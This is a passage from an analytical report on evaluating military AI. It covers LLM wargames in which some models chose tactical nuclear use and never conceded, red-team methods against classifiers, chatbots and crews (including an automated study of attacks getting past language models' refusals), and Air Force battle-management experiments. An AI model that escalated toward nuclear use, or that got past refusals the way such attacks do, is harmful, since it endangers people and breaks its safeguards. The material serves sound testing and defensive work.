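These models are old, and Lamparth and colleagues expected the discussions to improve, but newer models still do not reliably choose what people choose. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same briefings and options as groups of students in four crisis exercises. The models matched the students' choices in 25% to 54% of first-round decisions and 16% to 33% of second-round decisions. Each decision had three to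 six options, so random guessing would match about 17% to 33% of the time, roughly the same as the models' second-round rate.

However, the comparison used students rather than officers, and it seems to rest on one group's choice for each decision. A second group of students might also have disagreed with the first. Without knowing how often two such groups would agree, it is hard to say how much agreement a good simulated player should achieve.

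Historical records are another benchmark. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) compares models' choices with those of real states in territorial disputes involving superpowers between 1945 and 2015. This avoids relying on students, but a model may have memorized what happened from accounts of the crises in its training data.

### How the game changes the player

The format of a test can matter as much as the model. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in 21 nuclear crises. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of its games. When Jensen and colleagues asked it single questions, GPT-5.2, like all the other models, chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time.

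Game length may explain part of the difference. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a 2% chance of nuclear use on each turn would lead to it in about 28% of games. The rest may be because the models faced an opponent and could lose. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not fully explain the increase.

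Payne's models never chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. No people played the game, so it is unknown whether officers would have chosen any of them. According to a critique in War on the Rocks (2026), such games reveal little about nuclear conflicts controlled by people. This seems right about using the games to predict a war, but they are still useful for finding out how a model might behave if asked for advice.

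*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a November 2025 wargame in which ChatGPT 4.0, already an old model, played Russia against 15 NATO defence attachés and other senior military representatives. The crisis began with a Russian drilling platform near Svalbard. The AI invented a legal justification for the Russian presence, which led the allies to debate how to respond, and its quick replies kept them under pressure.

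The participants and outside experts on Russia found the model's behaviour coherent but too rational. It never made a nuclear threat, whereas all of Payne's games included nuclear signalling. Wolfe attributes the caution partly to the prompt, which penalised escalation. A program that uses a model as an opponent should record the prompt with the test results and try several versions, or it may train crews to beat only an unusually rational opponent.

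### Which uses the evidence supports

Language models are already good enough for some supporting tasks in a test. *Effective and responsible use of large language models in strategic wargaming* (2026) notes that wargames depend on scarce expertise. A model can draft intelligence reports or radio messages for an expert to correct. It can also run through a test script before the crew arrives, which may expose an ambiguous instruction. Wolfe's game supports using a model as an opponent to put a crew under pressure, though it did not compare the AI with a human playing Russia.

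Using a language model to simulate a staff officer is riskier. Trials at the US Army War College, described in Military Strategy Magazine, found that language models lacked reliable calculation, geographical reasoning and long-term memory. Newer models may do better, but if a simulated officer forgets where a brigade is, testers may blame the planning tool for a mistake that a real officer would not make.

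Simulated operators can suggest which displays or procedures are worth testing with people, but they produce many false positives. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of language models' results with those of 156 published experiments in psychology and management. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects found in the original studies. They also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people.

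Suppose a program is considering 100 changes to a display, 20 of which would help. At those rates, the simulation would recommend about 16 of the 20 useful changes and 66 of the 80 useless ones. Only about a fifth of its recommendations would be useful, which is no better than picking changes at random. The two rates are the highest across several models, so a particular model may do better, but a program should check its own model before using it to discard ideas.

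To estimate how often officers will accept wrong marks, testers need officers. They may need fewer of them if they use what Hullman and colleagues call statistical calibration, which combines a small human sample with a larger simulated one. In its simplest form, the calculation is

estimate = simulated rate in the large sample + (human rate − simulated rate) in the shared cases.

Suppose simulated officers accept 30% of 2,000 wrong marks. Testers then give 100 similar marks to both real and simulated officers. The real officers accept 48 and the simulated ones accept 33, a difference of 15 percentage points. Adding this difference to the original 30% gives an estimate that real officers would accept 45% of the 2,000 wrong marks.

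The combined estimate is more precise than the 100 real judgements alone only if the real and simulated officers agree often enough on the same marks. The real judgements alone have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. If the real and simulated officers disagree on 17 marks, adding the simulation reduces the margin only to about 8 points. If they disagree on 35, it increases the margin to about 11 points, and the testers would have done better to ignore the simulation. The testers cannot know how often the two groups disagree until they have tested the real officers.

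## Red teaming the system and its users

Simulated missions and synthetic images mostly test conditions that the testers thought of, but an enemy will look for the ones they missed. A red team tries to find those conditions first. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to a Prussian wargame of 1812 in which blue pieces represented Prussian troops and red pieces represented the enemy.

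### The model, the feeds and the routine

A red team testing the drone-video classifier has three kinds of target:

| Target | Example of an attack | What the testers measure |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Disguise a vehicle so that the classifier mislabels it | How often the mark is wrong |
| The interface and data feeds | Delay the video or interfere with a sensor | Whether the crew notices that its picture is out of date |
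| The crew's working routine | Send harmless vehicles past the camera just before an important one | Whether the crew still checks the important one |

Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red teams concentrate on the model and neglect the people and organisations around it. Nathaniel Bastian, a US Army officer who manages a DARPA programme on AI red teams, makes a similar complaint in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*. His briefing for companies, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), marks eight weak points, from the scene in front of the sensors, through the data feeds and stored training data, to the model in use. These extend well beyond the model, but none of them is the operator.

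Attacks on the analyst's routine can work even if the model makes no mistakes. Suppose an enemy drives 40 empty trucks past the camera and the classifier correctly marks every one as a truck. If the analyst spends 30 seconds on each mark, the trucks take up 20 minutes, and a missile launcher that passes in that time may be gone before anyone looks at it. A red team that scored only the model would report no failures.

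A small model fault can also become a team failure. Suppose a disguise makes the classifier mislabel 10 of 200 vehicles, each time with low confidence. Analysts who can see the confidence score and have a minute for each vehicle might catch eight of the errors and send two false reports. If the display draws every mark as the same red box and analysts have only ten seconds per vehicle, they might catch two and send eight false reports. The red team therefore needs to attack the system while analysts are using the real display and working at the real pace.

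Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that AI models are most fragile and automation bias is strongest in the conditions where autonomy is most useful, such as lost communications. The paper advocates a legal minimum of human involvement in lethal decisions, so it is not neutral. Still, its argument suggests that a good time for a red team to attack is when the radio link is failing and the crew is in a hurry.

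### Planning and running the attacks

The first step is to state the harm the attackers should try to cause. A specific goal, such as "make the crew report a civilian truck as military", gives them a target and lets the testers tell whether they succeeded. If they are told only to "break the AI", they are more likely to produce a collection of odd labels, many of them harmless. Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to start before anyone has built the system, by asking whether users might rely on it too much and how it will communicate uncertainty.

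Red teams need both technical and operational knowledge. An engineer may know which images confuse a classifier, while an experienced analyst knows which checks crews skip at the end of a shift. *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (Balazadeh, 2025) describes an August 2024 workshop where clinicians and computing specialists looked for realistic medical prompts that led language models to give harmful answers. The organisers argue that clinicians can find faults that developers without clinical expertise may not recognise. This is plausible, because a tester has to know that a dose is dangerous to report it.

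Testers must also decide how much to tell the attackers. A team with the design documents will probably find more faults per day, but a team without them gives a better idea of what an ordinary enemy could do. In its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), DARPA says it will give its red team different amounts of information to see how this affects the results. An enemy might also have inside help, a risk that Majumdar and colleagues say most AI experts fail to consider.

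Before the exercise, testers write down which systems are off limits, who can stop an attack and what happens if something goes wrong. Attacks on software belong in an isolated test environment, and attacks on moving vehicles need a safety officer who can take control. Crews should know that an attack may happen, but not when or how. Testers should also protect the findings, because an enemy could use a list of the system's weaknesses.

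Scripted attacks let testers compare crews or displays, because every crew faces the same problem at the same point, such as delayed video 12 minutes into the mission. Free play complements them because it can expose weaknesses that nobody thought to script. It is usually better to run the scripted attacks first, because a crew that has just spent an hour in free play will be suspicious of everything.

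For each success, the attackers should record the system version, the input, what the screen showed, what the crew did and how many attempts it took. The number of attempts is particularly important with language models because their answers vary, so "it failed in 3 of 10 attempts" is much more useful than "it failed".

Severity should depend on what the crew ends up doing, which can differ greatly from how badly the model performed:

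| Finding | Effect on the model | Effect on the crew | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A disguised truck looks like a bus to the classifier | Wrong label every time | Analysts correct it at a glance | Low |
| A break in the video freezes old marks on the screen | None | The crew sends a second drone to an empty road | Medium |
| Doubtful marks look the same as confident ones | None, since the model gives a low score | The crew reports a civilian truck as military | High |

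A team that rated only the model's errors would put these in almost the opposite order.

After the engineers fix a fault, the red team has to attack again. Majumdar and colleagues recommend tracking each problem, ranking it, fixing it and checking that the fix has not introduced new problems. They call red teaming without these steps "merely a performative exercise".

Repeating an attack a few times may not be enough to show that a fix worked. If the attack originally succeeded in one attempt out of ten, ten failed attempts in a row would happen 35% of the time even if the fix had done nothing. It takes 29 failed attempts in a row to bring that chance below 5%. The attackers should also try variations, because engineers sometimes block the exact attack in the report and leave the underlying weakness in place.

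Operators need to know which weaknesses remain unfixed. Callahan (2025), in *The Practical Role of ‘Test and Evaluation’ in Military AI*, suggests that red-team results can give them a "user's guide" to a system's weaknesses and reduce the mental effort of supervising it. Callahan works for Scale AI, an AI vendor, and offers no experiment to support the claim. A short list of serious weaknesses might well help operators, but a long one would give them more to remember under pressure.

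### Eight Marines and a detection robot

Attackers do not always need technical knowledge. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells a story from *Four Battlegrounds*, a 2023 book by the defence analyst Paul Scharre. DARPA was developing a robot that could detect people approaching an infantry squad. A squad of Marines walked around in front of it for six days to provide training data. On the seventh day, they tried to touch the robot without being detected.

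The robot detected none of the eight Marines. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him. Scharre attributes the result to distributional shift, where an AI has to interpret data unlike the data it was trained on. The training data here included people walking but nobody somersaulting.

The story is second-hand, since Scharre heard it from Phil Root, a DARPA official. The account also omits how many ordinary walkers the robot detected that day, so readers cannot tell whether the disguises made the difference. Scharre says the test does not indicate what AI could do in 2023, and it is an even poorer guide to detectors now. But the robot missed eight approaches, and one miss is enough to disprove a claim that a robot will detect anyone who comes near.

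The Marines would also have acted differently against a squad than they did against the robot. According to Root, the pair under the box were giggling so loudly that people could hear them the whole way. A sentry standing by the robot would have caught them easily. But a squad that had come to trust the robot might not have posted a sentry on that side. To find out, testers would have to repeat the game with a squad that was relying on the robot while doing its other work.

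### Clinicians and three language models

The Pentagon used a much larger red team to test AI for military medicine. CDAO ran the exercise with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence and military health bodies, and completed it in autumn 2024, according to the Defense Health Agency's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025). More than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts compared three language models on summarising clinical notes and answering questions as a medical advisory chatbot. They found more than 800 "potential vulnerabilities and biases", Fox reports in *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets*.

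Using clinicians was sensible, particularly for the summaries, because someone without medical training might not notice when a fluent summary leaves out a penicillin allergy. The exercise also had over 200 participants from different services and specialities, so it could cover far more kinds of patient than a small team of engineers could.

The 800 findings are harder to interpret. They average about four per participant, but the failure rate depends on how many prompts the participants tried. If they tried 8,000, 800 failures would be 10%, and if they tried 80,000, 1%. Neither would be the failure rate in a clinic, because the participants were deliberately looking for failures, which doctors don't do when treating patients. The findings are also only "potential" ones, since some may be duplicates or turn out to be harmless.

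The count also doesn't show how many of these errors would reach a patient. A doctor would probably see the allergy in the original notes, but would miss it if they read only the summary to save time. Finding out which happens more often requires a separate test, with planted omissions and doctors working at their normal pace.

The exercise was probably more useful as a source of test cases than as a measurement. Its organisers intended to turn the findings into datasets for evaluating later models, which would let testers try the same difficult cases on each new version. But developers who have seen the cases can train their models to pass them, so some should stay secret.

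### DARPA's SABER programme

Bastian's programme, SABER, aims to build a model red team for AI on the battlefield. Researchers have shown many ways to deceive AI, but mostly in laboratories where they controlled the data and could see inside the model. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) cautions that such attacks may not work as well in real operations. DARPA's programme page, *SABER*, describes the operational security risks of battlefield AI as largely unknown.

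SABER's plan has two nine-month exercises, one with an uncrewed ground vehicle and one with a rotary-wing drone. "Blue" teams provide the vehicles. The red team tries to impair the vehicles' perception by combining physical attacks, attacks on the AI, computer intrusion and electronic warfare. It has to consider several sensors at once, because the ground vehicle uses cameras and lidar (laser ranging) and the drone has ordinary and thermal cameras. The red team runs experiments after one, three, six and nine months, and the first provides a baseline.

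Bastian scores the red team's effectiveness as

*R* = 1 ÷ (*θ*ₚ*P* + *θ*ₜ*T* + *θ*꜀*C*)

*P* is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. *T* and *C* are the normalised time and cost of producing the attack, and the three weights *θ* add up to 1. A more damaging, faster or cheaper attack gives a higher *R*. The programme aims to raise *R* to 10%, then 20%, then 40% above the baseline.

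Suppose a vehicle averages 10 km/h normally and 6 km/h under attack, so that *P* is 0.6. If *T* and *C* are both 0.9 and the weights are equal, *R* is 1.25. If the team later learns to prepare the same attack faster and more cheaply, so that *T* and *C* fall to 0.5, *R* rises to about 1.88. This 50% improvement exceeds the 40% goal, even though the attack slows the vehicle no more than before. Rewarding cheap attacks is reasonable because an enemy can use them more often. But testers should publish *P*, *T* and *C* separately, so that a commander can tell whether the attacks did more damage or just became faster and cheaper to prepare.

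SABER is still at an early stage. DARPA awarded BAE Systems a $3.9 million contract in February 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). The software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May, with field tests still to come. As of October 2026, no results from the exercises appear to be public.

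Even good results would cover only part of a human-AI team. The main measures are the ground vehicle's average speed and the drone's mission success rate, and the drone's AI is meant to finish its mission without direct human control. In many units, however, someone will supervise the vehicle. An operator who notices it moving slowly along an open road for no reason could take over and save the mission. The exercises could test this with fairly little extra effort by adding an operator to some runs and timing how long the operator takes to notice the attack.

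### What a finding proves

A reproducible attack proves that a failure is possible under the recorded conditions, and sometimes that is enough for a decision. If a planning assistant can be led to put a hospital on a target list, program managers do not need to know exactly how often this happens before they act. A failed attack proves much less, because the attackers may have lacked time, skill or imagination.

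Fault counts can be misleading even when testers only want to compare two systems. If a red team finds 300 faults in model A and 200 in model B, A may be worse, or the team may have spent longer on it or tested it second, after getting better at finding faults. Testers can reduce these problems by attacking each model for the same number of hours and randomising the order. They should also compare serious faults, such as a false order to fire, separately from minor ones, such as a misspelt vehicle name.

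Running two red teams separately gives a rough idea of how many faults both have missed. Suppose one team finds 30 faults and the other finds 20, with 15 in common. The second team found half of the first team's faults. If it also found half of all the faults, there are about 40, and the two teams have found 35 of them. If the teams had only 3 faults in common, the same calculation would give about 200 faults, and the teams would have found 47 of them. The true total is probably higher in both cases, because the obvious faults are easy for both teams to find.

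Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teams neglect users, but they do not count how many exercises left users out. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) offers some support. It reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 with human attackers and 190 automated, with targets ranging from chat windows to deployed AI agents. These targets are very different from a crew working with a display, a radio and a deadline, although the review covered only public reports and would have missed classified military exercises.

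### How the briefing changes the results

The instructions in those 228 cases ranged from one sentence to more than 500 words. Some never explained what counted as harmful, while others gave detailed categories. Feffer and colleagues suspected that such differences affect what red teams find, so they ran an experiment that varied only the instructions.

The study used five real sets of instructions, from organisations including Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute. An AI model rewrote each set for three types of harm (physical, psychological and loss of human autonomy) at three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. For physical harm, the broadest version named only "physical harm", while the most specific named a particular poison. An AI attacker then produced 100 attacks from each version and tried them on five language models, for a total of 22,500 attempts. Another AI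 judged whether each attempt had obtained a harmful answer, and 20,812 results were usable.

| Feature of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Broad, intermediate or specific description of the harm | 18.3%, 16.1%, 17.3% |
| Short, medium or long | 18.0%, 14.9%, 19.2% |
| With or without examples | 21.7%, 14.4% |
| With or without definitions of harm | 15.1%, 18.7% |

The effect of detail varied by type of harm, which the averages do not show. Specific instructions worked best for psychological harm, with a success rate of 22.7%, and worst for physical harm, at 12.5%. Against GLM-5.2, the largest model tested, broad requests for physical harm worked 13.9% of the time and the most specific ones 5.3%, apparently because naming a severe harm made the model refuse.

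In Feffer and colleagues' statistical model, the length, detail, examples and definitions of red-teaming instructions together explained only about 6% of the variation in whether attacks succeeded. Their conclusion that instructions "strongly" shape the results of red teaming is therefore exaggerated. A typical change in the type of harm multiplied the odds of success by 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a typical change in the model under attack. These changes would raise a 17% success rate to about 20% and 21%, respectively, which suggests that the choice of harm matters nearly as much as the choice of model.

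The results for examples and definitions are weaker than 20,812 attacks might suggest, because both features stayed the same in every version of a given set of instructions. The comparison is therefore between five sets of instructions that also differed in other ways. The patterns held when the researchers used a more advanced model as attacker and as target, but every attacker was an AI, and no people took part.

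Military testers should therefore be careful about copying the winning format. Attackers in this experiment had to get a chatbot to produce harmful text, and part of the difficulty was getting past its refusals. Testers trying to fool a classifier with a disguised truck face no refusals. Human attackers might also respond quite differently to examples, perhaps copying them instead of thinking of new attacks.

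Testers should report the briefing they gave the attackers along with the findings, and try more than one briefing. They could randomly assign half the attackers a broad aim, such as getting the crew to report something false, and the other half a narrow one, such as getting a civilian truck reported as military. Each half would need several people, because some differences would come from the attackers themselves. If only the group with the broad aim found that the crew ignored frozen video, a test using only the narrow briefing would probably have missed a serious problem.

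## Comparing crews with and without AI in a battle lab

Testers can find out whether a crew would do better without AI by giving crews similar problems with and without the tool and comparing the results. A red team cannot show this, although it can show how a crew using AI fails. The US Air Force has run such comparisons since 2025 in a series of experiments called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Air Force officers have given unusually specific numbers from these experiments, but the numbers are easy to misread.

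### Two weeks in Las Vegas

The DASH sprints take place in Las Vegas under the Shadow Operations Center-Nellis, a squadron that tries out command-and-control software. In about two weeks, programming teams from several companies and one from the military each build a tool to help air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. The Air Force divides command and control into 52 separate decisions, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, and each 2025 sprint focused on one. A larger experiment in 2026, the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint (MASH), combined three decisions.

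| Experiment | Decision the tools supported | Coding teams |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Which actions are possible, permissible and desirable | 4 industry, 1 military |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Which weapon system to use against a target | 6 industry, 1 military |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Which full plan to follow, including support such as refuelling | 6 industry, 1 military |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three in sequence | 6 industry, 1 military |

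Henley (2025) reports in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* that US and Canadian battle managers in DASH 1 worked through a combat scenario without AI, then a similar but not identical one with the new tools. Henley works in public affairs for the Air Force's 505th Command and Control Wing, so her articles are official announcements rather than independent assessments.

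In DASH 2, the programmers watched crews work unaided before writing their tools. They then tried the tools in 45-minute simulated missions, often sitting next to the battle managers. The missions involved aircraft, Army missile defence batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber capabilities. One battle manager told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to make full use of the other services' systems. At the end, the Air Force compared crews using the tools with crews working without them.

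### Eight seconds against 16 minutes

Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the Air Force team in charge of DASH 1, said the tools had cut average decision time seven-fold. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as people alone and produced three times as many valid solutions. Its error rate was "on par" with that of the people working alone.

Three sets of figures exist for DASH 2. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the official announcement, gives one. Colonel John Ohlund, by then the team's director, gave another to DefenseScoop. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team, gave the third to The War Zone, which reported it in *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*.

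| Source of the figures | Speed | Number of options | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official announcement | Under 10 seconds | 30 times as many | Accuracy on par with people |
| Colonel Ohlund | 16 times as fast | 30 times as many | Error rates similar to people's |
| General Claude | About 8 seconds against 16 minutes | 10 against 3 | Options not always completely viable |

General Claude's times make the software 120 times as fast as the crews, far more than Ohlund's 16. Ohlund's figure may be lower because it includes the time people needed to use the software's recommendations. A crew working 16 times as fast would take one minute instead of 16, which would leave most of that minute for reading the recommendations and choosing one. This is a guess, because neither officer described how the Air Force measured the times.

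The counts of options differ too. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. General Claude's figure of ten may describe a different tool, or only the options a crew saw.

The disagreement about quality may be smaller than it looks. General Claude's example of an option that was not viable was software proposing an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloud, which can hide the target from the weapon's sensor. But crews make mistakes too. If the crew and the tool were each right 70% of the time, the crew's three options would include about one bad one and the tool's ten would include about three. The error rates would be on par, as the announcement claimed, but a battle manager would still have to find the tool's three bad options, or about 90 if it produced 300 options.

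The eight-second figure doesn't include the time needed to check the options. If a battle manager spends 45 seconds on each of ten options, the whole task takes more than seven and a half minutes. That is about twice as fast as the 16-minute time, not 120 times as fast. Testers should therefore time the task from when the problem arrives until the crew sends an approved order.

They should also score the plan the crew chooses. A tool that offers ten options will nearly always include a good one, but the crew may still pick a bad one, such as the infrared weapon.

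### 97% viable plans against 48%

Ohlund said that in DASH 3, AI tools generated courses of action in under a minute and that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that crews took around 19 minutes and that 48% of their plans met that standard. The operators came from the United States, Canada and Britain.

Ohlund added caveats in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The Air Force had deliberately given crews unfamiliar problems involving several services, with an hour to solve them and constant pressure to decide. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Crews also had to work with unclassified approximations of their usual networks and data, because getting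 new software approved for the real networks can take months.

People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which included spreadsheets on missiles and jammers. Crews often forgot or misremembered details. The company behind the best tool had prepared the material for its software by standardising the data, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the written guidance.

These caveats make 48% a poor estimate of how well battle managers plan in their normal jobs. The result is still relevant to a real war, where crews would also face unfamiliar problems with too little time. A tool that helps an inexperienced airman use a jammer could be valuable even if an electronic warfare specialist would not need it.

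The 97% figure is limited because the simulation did not fully include weather, so staff announced effects such as a closed airfield by hand. A tool could therefore have scored well even if it would not avoid the infrared weapon on a cloudy day. Ohlund also said his team observed no hallucinations, which Henley defines as incorrect or irrelevant outputs. By that definition, the best tool's 3% of unsound plans would count, so Ohlund presumably meant something narrower, such as invented facts.

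Generating courses of action faster also saves less time than the comparison with 19 minutes suggests, because it is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan. If all 13 steps took two hours, cutting this one from 19 minutes to one would shorten the process by 15%. Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

### What MASH added

MASH tested whether tools for different steps could work together. One tool proposed actions against a target, another ranked weapons and other capabilities for each action, and a third added the support each plan needed. Each simulation used tools from different companies, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them. Space Force personnel worked in the crews alongside Air Force battle managers.

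Henley explains in *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* that crews saw the same display whichever company's software was running. A clearer display therefore cannot be the reason if a crew does better with one company's software than with another's.

Errors can build up when tools are chained. If each of three tools is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be right only 73% of the time. At 97% each, the figure is 91%. The real result could be better or worse, since a later tool might reject an earlier one's mistake or build a convincing plan around it. Testers should save every tool's output so that they can find where a bad plan began.

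The published results are limited. Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, said that his team had taken 50 minutes to an hour to do one task a week earlier, and that with the tool it completed five or six. This is one officer's account, and the team had also gained a week's practice. Elizabeth Frost, who led MASH for the laboratory, said the volume and quality of submitted plans rose remarkably in the second week, but developers had also been changing the tools. Neither said what percentage of the plans were viable.

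In July 2026, DefenseScoop quoted Ohlund as saying that analysis of the data was still under way. As of October 2026, no full analysis appears to be public. Another DASH followed, with runs both with and without the companies' tools, but Henley's September announcement, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, contains no performance figures.

The Air Force also had only preliminary results after a one-week forerunner in September 2024, when Cannon said the software's results "certainly exceeded human ability" but that the data did not yet support final assertions, according to Henley's *Optimizing decision advantage through human-machine team experimentation*. Announcing early findings is reasonable when an experiment is meant to guide development, but a commander deciding whether to field a tool would need to know the number of crews, the number of plans and the scoring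 rules. The Air Force does not appear to have published any of these for the 2025 sprints.

### People, AI and both together

Frost told the Dayton Daily News that human-machine teams "will be able to outperform any person or machine working independently". To test this claim, an experiment needs three groups: people alone, the AI alone, and people using the AI.

| Comparison | Question it answers |
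|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | Does the tool help the crew? |
| People with AI against AI alone | Does the crew improve on the tool? |
| AI alone against people alone | Which does better without the other? |

DASH 1 and the final demonstrations in DASH 2 made the first comparison. The headline figures from DASH 3 come from the third comparison and don't measure how well a crew does with the tool. Nobody has published the share of viable plans that crews produced with the tool behind the 97% figure.

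Suppose crews using the tool scored 90%. An experiment with two arms would show a very large improvement over the 48% for crews alone. The third arm, which tests the tool alone, would show that people had made the tool's results seven points worse. That would fit Vaccaro and colleagues' pooled results, in which people tended to lower the score of an AI that was better than they were.

Program officials might still keep people in charge, because the few plans the crew corrects could be the dangerous ones, but the officials would know that the crew's review needed work. Perhaps battle managers were rejecting sound plans that used unfamiliar naval weapons.

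The AI-only arm is easy to run because it needs no crew. Testers give the software the same problems and send its top-ranked plan straight to the scorers, without anyone having to act on it in the simulator.

### Making the comparison fair

DASH 1's crews always worked without the tools first. By the second scenario they had already practised, so some of the seven-fold gain may have come from practice. The second scenario may also have been easier. The usual remedy is to have half the crews use the tool first, and to swap the scenarios so that each appears equally often with and without it. Some invented times show how this separates the two effects:

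| | First scenario | Second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | Without the tool: 20 minutes | With the tool: 8 minutes |
| Group B | With the tool: 12 minutes | Without the tool: 16 minutes |

Across both groups, crews average 18 minutes without the tool and 10 with it, so the tool saves eight minutes. In Group A alone, it appears to save 12, but practice accounts for four of them.

This design can fail if people learn something from the tool and still apply it when they work without the tool. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that DASH 2 had made him think about space, naval and cyber capabilities he would not otherwise have considered. If he later planned without the tool, he would probably do better than he did before using it. If testers expect a lot of this learning, they should use one set of crews with the tool and another without it, although that takes many more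 people.

It is hard to give crews with and without AI equal information. In DASH 3, the crews and the best tool started from the same 20 pages, but the tool used a version that engineers had cleaned up. Testers could give another group of crews the cleaned spreadsheets and an ordinary search function, without the AI. If those crews went from 48% to 80%, much of the benefit would come from tidier data, which the Air Force could provide right away.

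The company could fairly reply that preparing data is part of its product. In that case, testers should count the preparation time and change some of the data during the mission. If an engineer has to spend a day preparing each new missile table, the tool will be much less useful when the enemy uses a new missile.

Comparing the best of several tools with the average crew also favours the tools. Suppose seven tools are equally good, each producing viable plans 70% of the time, and testers score 20 plans from each. The best of the seven scores will average about 83% through luck alone. Such luck would not explain a gap between 97% and 48%, but it could easily make a useless tool appear to beat the crews when the real gap is small. Testers can avoid this problem by picking the best tool on one set of problems and scoring it on another. They should also publish the other tools' scores and the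 best crew's, so that readers can compare the best tool with the best crew, and the average tool with the average crew.

The final comparison also needs typical users who have not helped to develop the tools. DASH's participants were real battle managers, but a new crew would better show how an ordinary squadron would perform. That crew should get the normal amount of training first, or the test will mostly measure how confusing the tool is to first-time users.

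### Scoring plans without knowing who wrote them

Someone has to decide whether each plan is viable, and that person may favour the AI or distrust it. In blind scoring, the scorers do not know whether a plan came from a crew, a tool or both. The Air Force does not appear to have said who scored the DASH 3 plans or whether they knew the source. In MASH, the operators who used the tools also acted as expert evaluators, with the developers sitting directly behind them. This is a quick and convenient way to get feedback, but the operators could not score blind, and some may have been reluctant to criticise the tools while the developers could hear them.

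Blinding the scorers takes preparation, because plans from software can be easy to recognise. They may be longer, tidier or more precise, with take-off times given to the second. Testers can copy every plan into the same form, round the times and remove any explanation of how the author reached the plan. They can then mix the plans and give each one to two scorers. Afterwards, they can ask the scorers to guess each plan's source. If half the plans came from crews and half from software, scorers who guess right 85% of the time were not really blind.

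The scorers also need a written definition of "viable". A checklist might cover whether the aircraft have enough fuel, whether they arrive in time, whether the rules of engagement allow the attack and whether the weapon works in the forecast weather. Without the last item, a scorer could pass a plan that uses the infrared weapon in cloud. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a DASH 3 participant, called some AI outputs "about 80% solutions" that gave her a good start. Testers have to decide beforehand whether such a plan passes as it is or only after a person has finished it.

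A crew or tool can also produce a viable plan but miss a much better one. In the 2024 forerunner, Cannon's team examined completeness, which included whether the software had considered all the available weapons and other means. Experts can list good options for each problem before the test, so that scorers can see which ones a crew or tool missed. DOT&E's *Design of Experiments*, guidance from the Pentagon's operational test office, calls for experts to choose the main measures early in planning. Choosing early also stops testers from picking whichever measure makes the tool look best.

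### How many crews are enough

Suppose a program wants to know whether a tool raises the share of viable plans from 48% to 60%. Testers usually accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference, in either direction, when there is none. They also want an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real, which statisticians call 80% power. With *p*₁ and *p*₂ as the two shares, the number of plans needed in each arm is about

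*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Here the calculation is 7.84 × (0.2496 + 0.24) ÷ 0.0144, which gives 267 plans per arm.

That would be enough if every plan came from a different crew. Plans by the same crew tend to resemble each other, because a crew that misunderstands jammers will probably get several plans wrong for the same reason. The within-crew correlation, *ρ*, measures this resemblance. It is 0 if two plans by one crew are no more alike than plans by different crews, and 1 if a crew's plans all succeed or all fail together. When each crew writes *m* plans, testers have to multiply the sample by

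1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

With ten plans per crew and a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 2.8. The program then needs about 748 plans per arm, or 75 crews. If the two arms use different people, it needs 150 crews in total.

Asking each crew for more plans helps less than one might expect:

| Plans per crew | Plans needed per arm | Crews needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 267 | 267 |
| 5 | 481 | 97 |
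| 10 | 748 | 75 |
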